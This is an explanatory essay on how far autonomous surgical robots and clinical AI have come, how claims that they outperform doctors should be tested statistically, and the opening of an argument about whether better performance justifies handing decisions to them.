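# Trusting fully autonomous medical robots once they perform better than humans

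## What a fully autonomous medical robot is and how far the technology has come

A fully autonomous medical robot makes and carries out clinical decisions without a human approving or directing them. The term here includes both machines that act on the body, such as a surgical arm that cuts and stitches, and software that carries out its own clinical decisions, such as a program that renews prescriptions. Surgical robots have been in hospitals since the 1990s and are now used in almost a quarter of operations in the United States, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), but a surgeon ordinarily controls every movement.

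Engineers have practical reasons for wanting more autonomy. A machine's stitching need not vary with the surgeon's training or tiredness, and ageing populations need more operations every year. In *Medical robotics*, an editorial in Science Robotics, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed a scale of autonomy that much of the field has since adapted. They also asked, almost in passing, whether people should trust fully autonomous medical robots if the machines turn out to perform better than humans, but they left the question open.

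### Remote control, automatic execution and autonomous decision

"Robotic surgery" covers three quite different arrangements. Most of it is remote control, or teleoperation, in which a surgeon sits at a console and the machine reproduces the surgeon's hand movements, perhaps scaled down. The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, works this way.

Some machines carry out a human plan automatically, but they are not fully autonomous because a person made the clinical decision beforehand. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then follow a programmed sequence to cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, gives this example and two others: the robotic milling of bone before a joint implant, and radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a preplanned dose of radiation to a target in the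 brain. Patients already receive all three treatments, and no one guides the beam or the cutter by hand.

A machine makes an autonomous decision when it works out what to do for a particular patient, chooses one course of action and carries it out. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises a 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that divides autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A laser that follows the surgeon's settings executes but does not select. Anyone judging a proposed handover needs to know whether the machine would do the selecting, because that is where the clinical decision is made.

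Yang and colleagues grade autonomy in six levels. The examples below are theirs, apart from the bone-milling robot at level 3.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The machine follows the user's commands | A surgical arm that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control while the machine guides or restrains | An arm with "virtual fixtures", software limits on where the instrument can go |
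| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a task and the machine performs it | The surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should run and the robot sews it |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The machine devises strategies and a human selects or approves one | A robot that plans how to mill a patient's bone, then mills it under the surgeon's eye |
| 4, high autonomy | The machine makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon (hypothetical) |
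| 5, full autonomy | The machine needs no human | A "robotic surgeon" able to do whatever a general surgeon does (hypothetical) |

A system does not need the breadth of Level 5 to be fully autonomous. If it makes one kind of decision with nobody approving or directing it, it is fully autonomous for that decision, even if it can do nothing else.

The level numbers also don't always mean the same thing. *Surgery 4.0* places laser eye surgery and bone milling at level 4, although a human has validated the plan, which would put them lower under the 2017 definitions. This is probably because a later version of the scale redefined the level. In that version, which Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) describe in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, a level 4 machine carries out complete procedures from plans that a human has approved. A hospital committee therefore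 learns rather little from a manufacturer's claim of "level 4" unless it also knows who chose the plan.

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records and found 49 surgical robots cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. One of the level 3 robots mills bone for knee and hip implants, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. Even with these, the surgeon reviews the robot's proposed plan and decides whether it goes ahead. Only 19 of the 49 robots came with clinical test data, including all three at level 3.

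Lee and colleagues put surgeon-driven machines such as the da Vinci at level 1, while the 2017 scale puts them at level 0. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, uses the older scale and puts most commercial systems at level 0, though these are the same machines.

### STAR: live pigs, with a human choosing the plan

Research prototypes are more autonomous than any robot on the market. The prototype with the most fully reported tests in living animals is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR). Saeidi and colleagues used it to join two cut ends of small bowel, an operation called anastomosis. Surgeons in the United States do well over a million anastomoses a year, and a join that leaks can be dangerous.

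STAR has two robotic arms, one holding a suturing tool and the other a camera. The team first placed markers visible in near-infrared light at the corners of the tissue. A neural network tracked the markers to detect the pause between breaths, when the bowel lies still. The robot then generated two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches in the corners, where leaks are hard to prevent. The operator picked one. STAR placed a stitch, waited while an assistant cleared the loose thread, then tightened the stitch and imaged the tissue again. If the bowel had shifted by more than 3 mm, the system notified the operator to begin a new plan. When a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the tool's position and the robot continued. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* describes the plan as rigid and predetermined, which understates the replanning, although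 a person approved every plan.

In the comparison with several surgeons, STAR sewed five joins in artificial bowel, while four surgeons sewed four by hand through keyhole incisions and four with a da Vinci. STAR needed 0.17 extra attempts per stitch, against 1.03 by hand and 0.44 with the da Vinci. Its stitches were also more evenly spaced, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) of 26 per cent, against 45 and 41. STAR was slower, taking 55 minutes on average, against 51 by hand and 32 with the da Vinci.

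The comparison in live animals was smaller: STAR operated on four pigs, and a surgeon working by hand operated on one. For safety, the team increased human control by having the operator also fine-tune the robot's starting position and approve each firing of the needle.

| Live pigs | STAR (four animals) | Surgeon (one animal) |
|---|---|---|
| Stitches right at the first attempt | 66% of 86 | 57% of 21 |
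| Average time | 62 minutes | 25.6 minutes |
| Pressure the join held after a week (test ceiling 1.2 psi) | 0.12, 0.23, 1.2 and 1.2 psi | 1.2 psi |
| Width of the channel left open | 85 to 95% | 90% |

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on preventing leaks and keeping the bowel open. That is a generous reading of the pressure tests, because two of the robot's four joins gave way far below the pressure that the surgeon's single join withstood. One control animal is too few to show whether the robot matches surgeons, but the pig experiments do show that the method works in tissue that moves with breathing. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a 2024 review, places STAR at level 3, which is consistent with the operator's role in the procedure.

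### SRT-H: no human choosing, on dead tissue

Three years later an overlapping team, again led by the Johns Hopkins roboticist Axel Krieger, built a system that chooses the steps without a human. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two layers. The upper layer processes the camera image and issues an instruction in ordinary language, either the next task or a correction. The lower layer turns that instruction into movements of the instruments. The team used imitation learning for both layers, recording experts as they repeatedly performed the steps and training the network to reproduce them. The team also recorded deliberate small errors, such as a clipper slightly off target, so that the system could learn from examples of recovery.

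Krieger told Science Friday that gallbladder surgery has three large parts: freeing the organ from the liver, clipping and cutting the artery and the bile duct, and taking the organ out. SRT-H did the middle part. It located the artery and the duct, put three clips on each and cut between the clips. TechRound counts 17 steps and wrongly presents them as the whole removal.

The system succeeded on all eight excised pig gallbladders in the test, but eight trials are too few to rule out failures that haven't appeared yet. It often missed at first and then corrected itself. Kim and colleagues describe the runs as free of human intervention. The robot did choose and carry out its movements without help, but a person had to change one of the instruments when it signaled for a change, according to a New York Post report relayed by Awesome Capital (2025). The only comparison with a human was small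 and involved a single surgeon. The robot moved more smoothly than the surgeon but more slowly, partly because the team ran it at low speed so that someone could step in.

The main limit on the SRT-H result is that the robot worked on excised organs, which do not breathe or bleed. STAR coped with living tissue, but a human chose its plan, whereas SRT-H made that choice itself. Krieger named live pigs as the next step, followed by a first study in humans. Asked whether he meant a robot working independently of surgeons, he said a surgeon would always supervise.

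### Living animals in 2025 and 2026

Other groups have since reported autonomous work in living animals. In August 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced that a system guided only by ordinary endoscope images had held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. The engineers trained the system in simulation, then used it on the real robot without further training. It performed these as separate tasks, and the university describes it as a third hand for the surgeon. The announcement does not include the number of attempts or failures.

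The boldest claim comes from Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, which says its Toumai robot operated on the gallbladder and bile duct of a 30 kg pig without human intervention on 24 December 2025. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* reports, based on the company's statement, that the robot completed 88 per cent of the steps at the first attempt and corrected itself on the others. Quast, in *No Hands on Deck*, an overview from a patent firm, adds that MedBot had trained the underlying model on 23,000 recorded operations and that no peer-reviewed paper had yet appeared. If the account is accurate, Toumai combined what STAR and SRT-H had achieved separately, but a company's statement about one animal is weak evidence.

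The eye-surgery robot ARISE, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has firmer evidence and a narrower job. It injects drugs beneath the retina or into the retina's tiny veins. Bian, Deng and Li tested it on artificial eyes, excised pig eyes and the eyes of living animals. They report that all 16 injections of each of three kinds succeeded, with positioning errors 80 per cent smaller than in manual surgery and 55 per cent smaller than in teleoperated surgery. According to China Daily (2026), the software provides three-dimensional perception, positioning and control of the needle's path. These functions help the robot reach a target, but not decide whether the eye needs an injection or assess whether the animal sees better afterwards.

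A machine can also assist throughout an entire operation while doing only a small part of the work. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, from September 2026, describes a system that controlled the camera view throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects. The surgeon still operated, but had a lower workload than when a human assistant controlled the camera.

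None of this work involved autonomous surgery on a patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in humans, nor do the later studies described here. The lasers and bone mills do treat patients, but they carry out a surgeon's plan.

### Why the humanoid operations were not autonomous

In July 2026 a team at the University of California San Diego reported two operations on live animals with human-shaped robots. In one, a humanoid robot worked with a human assistant to remove a gallbladder, and in the other, two humanoids worked side by side. A surgeon at a console controlled the robots' movements, which puts them at level 0 on the 2017 scale, the same as an ordinary da Vinci. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* and the American College of Surgeons'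 *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) both call the robots teleoperated.

The experiment was about access to surgery. The robots weigh about 60 pounds each, compared with about 1,800 for a specialised surgical system, and could go to places that will never have a purpose-built operating room. The robots needed recalibrating several times, and the operations took much longer than with existing equipment. The engineers hope to build an autonomous surgical assistant one day, but these two operations provide no evidence of how well a machine makes decisions.

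### Software that decides alone

Software can meet the definition of full autonomy without touching anyone. A program that reads a scan and sends the patient a result, or that changes a dose, has made and carried out a clinical decision if no clinician signs it off. The prescribing programmes in the US state of Utah are an example. The same program is only advisory if a doctor must approve its output, so its autonomy depends at least as much on the hospital's workflow as on its code.

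Most of the evidence on machines that make clinical decisions comes from software rather than surgical robots, because researchers can run a program over thousands of stored cases and compare its answers with those of doctors, whereas each test of a surgical robot uses up an organ or an animal. The software results do not necessarily apply to surgery. Picking the right drug is no evidence that a program can handle a bleeding artery, and a pharmacist may catch a wrong prescription before the patient swallows it, whereas cutting a bile duct injures the patient immediately.

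In surgery, the premise that robots outperform humans is still an assumption. Machines have beaten surgeons at spacing stitches in artificial bowel and at positioning a needle in an eye, but no one has shown that a robot achieves better patient outcomes than surgeons across a whole operation. That could still happen, and the pace of progress since 2022 is a reason to think in advance about the handover from surgeons to robots.

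Deciding whether to hand control to a medical robot involves four questions. Is the robot better, at what, and better than whom? If it is, should it make the decision or only advise the person who does? Can the people who depend on it trust it? Does the patient agree? A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the next. A robot might be better on average and still be the wrong choice to put in charge, and a patient may turn down one that would have helped her.

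## Testing the claim that the robot performs better

A claim that a robot outperforms doctors depends on five choices: the human standard it is measured against (the comparator), the outcome, the patients, the setting and the length of follow-up. Changing any one of them can reverse the conclusion. An ethics committee should therefore ask for one sentence that specifies all five, because a claim that can't be stated this way hasn't been tested. An example is "In adults having planned gallbladder surgery at this hospital, the robot causes fewer bile duct injuries within a year than the hospital's own surgeons do."

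### How the choice of comparison changes the winner

Gallbladder removal illustrates the problem because hospitals already use robots for it and record the results. Surgeons control these robots, so the results are not evidence about machine judgement, but comparisons involving autonomous robots can mislead for the same statistical reasons. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) covers 737,908 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. The researchers used some of the records to build a score for each patient's risk of complications, then compared robotic surgery with ordinary keyhole surgery in the other 295,807 patients, split into three risk groups.

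| Outcome | Patients | Surgeon-controlled robot | Keyhole surgery by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bile duct injury needing surgical repair, within a year | All | 0.72% | 0.23% |
| Another operation, within 90 days | All | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Any complication, within 90 days | All | 28.8% | 25.9% |
| Any complication, within 90 days | Low risk | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| Any complication, within 90 days | Medium risk | 16.2% | 18.8% |
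| Any complication, within 90 days | High risk | 52.1% | 53.0% |

In the last four rows, robotic surgery had more complications overall but fewer in each of the three groups that make up the total, though the difference is statistically clear only in the middle group. This apparent contradiction is called Simpson's paradox. It can occur here only if the robotic group contained a larger share of high-risk patients, which raised its overall rate. For a particular patient, the rate among similar patients is a better guide than the overall rate, and a committee that saw only the overall rate would draw the wrong conclusion about complications.

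But bile duct injuries were about three times as common with the robot in every risk group. Even low-risk patients who had robotic surgery had more of these injuries than high-risk patients who had the ordinary kind (0.47 against 0.33 per cent), so a harder mix of patients can't explain the difference. Mullens and colleagues suggest that some surgeons were still learning to use the robot. Robotic surgery therefore did better on complications within a risk group but worse on bile duct injuries.

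The choice of which surgeons to compare the robot with matters just as much. If an autonomous robot injured the duct in 0.5 per cent of similar patients, its injury rate would be lower than that of surgeons who use robots but much higher than that of surgeons who operate by hand.

The human injury rate used as a benchmark depends on which injuries are counted and when the data were collected. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review of the operation, reports that surgeons cause a major bile duct injury in 0.1 per cent of planned operations and 0.3 per cent of emergencies. Including minor injuries raises the rates to 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. A company that compared only its robot's major injuries with the human rate for all injuries could make an ordinary robot look excellent. Using old human rates also makes a robot look better. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct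 (BABD) injury classification” system* cites an analysis of 307,788 cases in which the injury rate fell from 0.69 per cent in the late 1990s to 0.22 per cent in 2010–2014.

Follow-up has to be long enough for the harm to appear. Bile usually leaks soon after a bile duct injury, whereas a stricture (a scarred, narrowed duct) typically shows up late. A trial that follows patients for only 30 days could therefore detect the leaks but miss many of the strictures.

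A machine can perform worse in a clinic than in a laboratory test, even when the patients' disease is the same. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, in primary care offices where staff with four hours' training took the photographs. The program caught 87 per cent of cases, while an almost identical version had caught 97 per cent on a laboratory dataset. The clinic trial also used a stricter reference standard, so the photographs account for only part of the ten-point gap.

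### Better, or merely not much worse

A superiority trial, one of the two usual designs for comparing two treatments, tests whether the robot's results are better than the surgeons'. Researchers estimate the difference between the robot's rate of harm and the surgeons', with a 95 per cent confidence interval. The robot passes only if every value in that interval would mean that it does less harm.

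A non-inferiority trial is designed to show only that the robot is not worse than surgeons by more than a margin fixed in advance. This is reasonable when the robot has some other advantage, such as being available at night or in a town without a surgeon. But non-inferiority by itself does not show that the robot is better, and its value depends on the margin. If surgeons injure 0.3 per cent of patients and the margin is another 0.3 percentage points, a robot that injures nearly twice as many patients can pass.

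A small superiority trial that finds "no significant difference" does not show that the robot and humans perform equally well, though it is often taken as evidence that they do. With few patients, the confidence interval is wide and may be consistent with the robot being either much safer or much more dangerous than humans.

Either design needs many patients when the harm is rare. Suppose again that surgeons injure the duct in 0.3 per cent of operations. A trial would need roughly 15,600 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a robot halves that rate. It would need about 47,000 in each to have the same chance of showing that an equally good robot is no more than 0.1 percentage points worse. No autonomous surgical robot has been tested on anywhere near that many patients.

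### What eight successes in eight can show

Kim and colleagues accurately report that the robot SRT-H succeeded in every attempt to clip and cut the ducts and arteries of dead pigs' gallbladders. But its true failure rate could still be high.

If the robot fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − p)⁸. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

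p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

A robot that fails almost a third of the time would still complete eight trials without a failure about one time in twenty. The result therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly 31 per cent, at the usual one-sided 95 per cent confidence level.

The same reasoning gives a shortcut called the rule of three. For n cases without a failure, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The shortcut is rough for very small samples (it gives 37.5 per cent for eight cases) but good for a few dozen cases or more.

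| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot would need about 1,000 consecutive operations without a major bile duct injury to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its injury rate is no higher than 0.3 per cent, the human rate in emergency operations. For planned operations, where the human rate is 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000. A single injury would raise the requirement for emergency operations to about 1,580.

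A robot with a true injury rate of 0.1 per cent, a third of the emergency benchmark, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury, so failing to do so is weak evidence against it. Eight operations without an injury are also weak evidence in a robot's favour, since a surgeon who injures 0.3 per cent of patients would achieve the same result 98 per cent of the time.

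The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble future patients. The eight test cases were organs on a bench, not living people with inflamed gallbladders, so the 31 per cent bound applies only to other organs tested in the same way.

### Why agreement with doctors cannot prove superiority

Software can go through hundreds of cases quickly, which makes it easier to test enough of them, but someone still has to decide which answers are right. The simplest method is to check whether the program gives the same answer as a doctor. The doctor then scores 100 per cent by definition, so the machine can at best tie. It is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the doctor, and marked right whenever it makes the same mistake.

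If doctors get 90 of 100 diagnoses right and a machine agrees with them in 81 cases, the machine could be much worse than the doctors or slightly better. If all ten of the doctors' mistakes are among the cases where the two agree, the machine is right in only 71. If all ten are among the disagreements, and the machine gets those ten right, it is right in 91.

A company called Doctronic has published similar numbers. Its chatbot takes a patient's history, lists possible diagnoses and proposes treatment, and Utah has let the company use its software to renew prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic told regulators its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. A co-founder called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor." AP reported in July 2026 that the system's diagnoses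 matched doctors' 80 per cent of the time, and that no one outside the company had reviewed its paper.

The company's paper, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), reports that the chatbot and clinician agreed on 81 per cent of diagnoses (405 of 500) and confirms the 99.2 per cent figure for plans (496 of 500). The cases were consecutive video consultations from the first week of March 2025. The chatbot interviewed each patient, a clinician then saw the patient, and a language model, GPT-4, judged whether their notes agreed.

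The clinicians received the chatbot's notes before each consultation, which makes the agreement much less impressive. Several of the clinicians' notes in the appendix refer to the intake for the patient's history, and one records that the clinician went over the plan from the intake with the patient, who agreed to it. In a case like that, the clinician and the chatbot agree at least partly because the clinician adopted the chatbot's plan.

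The same case shows how generous the scoring could be. A woman had a sore throat, and the chatbot ranked a viral infection as the most likely diagnosis. Its plan was a strep test, followed by antibiotics if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for it straight away. GPT-4 counted the two plans as compatible, even though the diagnoses didn't match.

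Hayat and colleagues concede in their limitations section that their results "show agreement, not accuracy". They did not follow patients to find out who had been right. Only 3 per cent of the cases were highly complex, and every author owns equity in the company. The study also tested urgent-care consultations, whereas the Utah programme renews existing prescriptions, and the two tasks can go wrong in different ways.

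The paper's best evidence is a doctor's review of 97 cases in which GPT-4 had judged the chatbot's and the clinician's diagnoses to be different. The doctor preferred the chatbot's notes in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine, found the diagnoses to be the same in 36, and could not decide in 17. This favours the chatbot, but the doctor could tell which notes were the chatbot's, and reviewing only disagreements can't reveal mistakes that both the chatbot and the clinician made.

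A system can also perform well while often disagreeing with doctors. Hayat and colleagues cite a study of 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, in which software from the company K Health agreed with clinicians only 56.8 per cent of the time. Expert judges rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1 per cent of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1 per cent. Judged by agreement alone, the software would have looked mediocre. To find out who was right, evaluators need an independent standard, which can be a panel that doesn't know whose answer is whose, a definitive test or, best of all, what later happened to the patient.

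### IDx-DR: a trial against fixed thresholds

The 2018 trial of IDx-DR tested the software against an independent standard. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina and reports, without a doctor reading the images, whether a patient has more than mild diabetic eye disease and needs a specialist. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

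Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and obtained full results for 819. Specialist photographers took a second, more detailed set of images, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the program's output. The program found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it caught) was 87.2 per cent, and its specificity (the share of healthy or mildly affected patients it correctly cleared) was 90.7 per cent. The FDA then authorised it, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine cleared for sale in the United States.

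The trial had no group of doctors examining the same patients. The program exceeded the goals that the company and the FDA had agreed on, which were 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. But the trial's formal hypothesis tests used lower thresholds of 75 per cent for sensitivity and 77.5 per cent for specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be somewhat below the 85 per cent goal.

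Abràmoff and colleagues do cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly caught 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by a similar standard. This makes it plausible that the program is more sensitive than many specialists, but those doctors saw other patients at other times. For someone who would otherwise skip the examination, the relevant comparison is with no examination.

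The trial also had to measure a narrow outcome, diabetic eye damage. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had some form of glaucoma. The program was not designed to detect glaucoma, but an eye doctor might have noticed it, and a comparison restricted to diabetic damage does not count that in the doctor's favor.

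Later trials have largely kept this design. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested a newer program, AEYE-DS, against a reading centre in three studies with more than 1,200 patients. Most of the team work for the company that makes the program. A randomised trial called ACCESS tested something closer to patients' lives, which was whether young people with diabetes completed their eye screening. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous AI raised the share who did to 100 per cent. This benefits patients, though completing a screening is only a step towards saving their sight.

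### AI against clinicians in 2025 and 2026

The most striking head-to-head results come from language models that reason about cases, and none of them tests a machine that operates on patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, tabulates the main results, including experiments by McDuff et al. (2025), Tu et al. (2025), Saab et al. (2026), Liévin et al. (2026) and Brodeur et al. (2026).

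| Experiment | Test | Measure | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | 302 difficult cases published in a medical journal | Correct diagnosis among the top ten | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Tu and colleagues | 159 scenarios, text chat with actors | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 66% | 78% |
| Saab and colleagues | Chats with actors, plus skin photographs, heart tracings and documents | Correct diagnosis among the top three | 68% | 80% |
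| Liévin and colleagues | 100 scenarios with actors over several visits | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 76 real emergency-room cases, text only | Exact or close diagnosis | 55.3% | 67.1% |

The AI did better in all five experiments, by margins that together are hard to explain by luck. The models are old by the standards of late 2026. Brodeur and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, and Liévin and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Current systems would probably do better on the same tests than the table shows.

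The tests do favour the machine, though. In three of the experiments, doctors had to consult by typing, which chatbots always do and doctors rarely do, so they could not examine the patient or hear how she sounded. The published cases had already been solved and written up, so they contain enough clues to reach the answer, whereas a patient at her first appointment may leave out the fact that matters.

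The emergency-room experiment is the most persuasive of the five because it used real cases that had not been simplified into puzzles. But it included only 76 cases, so a lead of 11.8 percentage points amounts to about nine patients. The margin of error is roughly 15 points either way if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The real margin is probably narrower because the doctors and the model judged the same patients, but this one result isn't enough to establish which performs better.

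*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares doctors with a system called Doctorina (not to be confused with Doctronic) and with four newer general models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 cases. Many small decisions went into the ranking. Doctorina's score comes from one run, each general model gets one answer per case, and the doctors' score is an average over those who took the case. Reviewers graded Doctorina and the doctors together and the general models in a separate batch. A language model can answer the same case differently on another run, so a buyer would want to know how much its scores vary between runs and whether anyone picked the run after seeing the scores.

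All of these experiments measured diagnoses or plans. A better diagnosis should improve health only if it changes the treatment, the treatment works and the patient takes it. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of systems that carry out multistep tasks, finds that most studies still use public datasets, old records, simulated clinics or limited expert ratings. It also warns that test questions may have leaked into the models' training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Very few evaluations covered everyday work such as writing prescriptions, according to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*.

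The gap between test scores and performance at work matters more for a machine that acts alone. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) says a model with a good score on isolated questions may still fail when it has to use other software, keep track of long records or see a case through. It recommends judging readiness separately at each of these levels. A hospital that wants to hand over prescription renewals should therefore ask for results on that task in its own record system, and treat a high exam score as a reason to run that test.

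### What an average hides

A robot can perform better than humans on average and still be much worse for some patients. If human care has a 2 per cent complication rate, and the robot halves that rate in a group making up 90 per cent of patients but doubles it in the remaining group, the overall rate falls to 1.3 per cent, although the 10 per cent of patients in the smaller group would be better off with a human.

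A trial can easily end up excluding such groups from its results. The main analysis in the IDx-DR study left out 73 people who had completed the procedures, 40 because they had no completed grading from the reading centre and 33 because the program rejected their photographs as too poor. Almost half of them had clouded lenses or lenses that the graders couldn't assess, compared with a tenth of those in the main analysis. The study's main accuracy results are therefore more representative of people with clear lenses than of people with cataracts.

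Even within a group, the AUROC, which developers often report, doesn't show whether a model's risk estimates are accurate. It measures how well the model ranks patients, as the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A model could give every patient ten times her true risk and still rank them perfectly. An autonomous system that treats everyone whose estimated risk is above 20 per cent would then treat people whose real risk is just over 2 per cent. Such a system needs calibrated estimates, meaning that about 20 in every 100 patients with a score of 20 per cent turn out to have the disease. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests four AI agents that build medical prediction models by themselves, and concludes that performance on the main target is not enough to judge the results. Calibration and robustness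 across patient groups need separate checks.

A simple count of complications also treats minor and severe errors alike. A robot that prevents ten minor wound infections per thousand operations but causes one additional death has fewer complications than the surgeon it replaced. The comment in Nature Medicine describes a benchmark called NOHARM, which tested 31 language models on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 per cent of cases. A model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on other tests, so the model with the highest score for medical knowledge may not be the safest.

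Trials also include few severe cases. IDx-DR caught 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 86 per cent. A committee that cares most about the worst errors should ask for a test with many more of the cases in which those errors occur, even if that makes the sample unrepresentative.

A fault in a robot's software can harm patients on the same day at every hospital that uses the software, while a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients.

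Suppose a country performs 100,000 gallbladder operations a year. Surgeons who injure the bile duct in 0.3 per cent of patients cause 300 injuries, spread across the year and many hospitals. A robot that normally injures 0.1 per cent would cause about 100. Now suppose a faulty update raises its rate to 5 per cent for one week. The robot would injure roughly 96 people that week and 194 over the year. Its annual average would still be clearly better than the surgeons', but about half of the injuries would occur in that one week, and the specialists who repair bile ducts could not treat all those patients promptly.

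Linked failures also weaken the rule of three, which assumes that each operation is an independent test. If outcomes at the same hospital tend to be similar, perhaps because the operations share cameras and the same kind of patients, 1,000 operations provide less information than 1,000 independent ones. To estimate the equivalent number of independent operations, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of operations at each hospital and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 operations at each of ten hospitals and a modest correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 operations are equivalent to about 168 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to about 1.8 per cent. Testers also have to assume a value for the correlation, because they can't tell from a run without failures whether failures cluster.

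Adding hospitals reduces that problem but does nothing about a fault in the software they share. If a bug appears only when a clock changes or a new camera is installed, and neither happened during the trial, the trial could not have revealed it, however many patients took part. Engineers have to look for such faults by creating the conditions that might trigger them. An update can also introduce new faults. Abràmoff and colleagues had an outside firm lock IDx-DR before their trial began, so their results apply to that version of the program. After a substantial update, the count of event-free cases arguably has to start again for whatever the update could have affected, which is one reason to keep monitoring a system after its release.

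## Deciding whether better performance justifies delegation

Suppose a robot has passed every test and does better than a hospital's own surgeons. The hospital still has to decide whether to let the robot make the decision. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Clinicians should give each patient the available option with the best expected outcome (the average of everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is).
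2. For this decision, in patients like these, the option with the best expected outcome is to let the robot decide.
3. Therefore the robot should decide.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

Bjerring and Busch defend a similar argument in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. A family doctor who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If a program outperforms the specialist in the same respects, the specialist should defer to the program for the same reason. Bjerring and Busch think this duty holds only if nothing outweighs it.

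Their duty, though, concerns software that a doctor consults, and a doctor who follows its advice still makes the decision. Moving from "doctors should follow the robot" to "the robot should decide" requires the further claim that the robot does better alone than a doctor who has its advice. A trial that compares the robot with unaided doctors can't support that claim.

### Is delegation permitted or required?

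The "should" in the conclusion could mean only that the hospital may let the robot decide, or it could mean that using a human instead would be wrong.

Premise 1 supports the stronger conclusion, but taken literally it implies that most ordinary medicine is wrong. In any hospital one surgeon has the best results, and the others operate anyway. Few people would say that a hospital wronged a patient because its second-best surgeon took out her gallbladder. Hospitals actually follow a rule closer to "every patient should get care of a good standard", which allows both a good surgeon and a better robot to operate.

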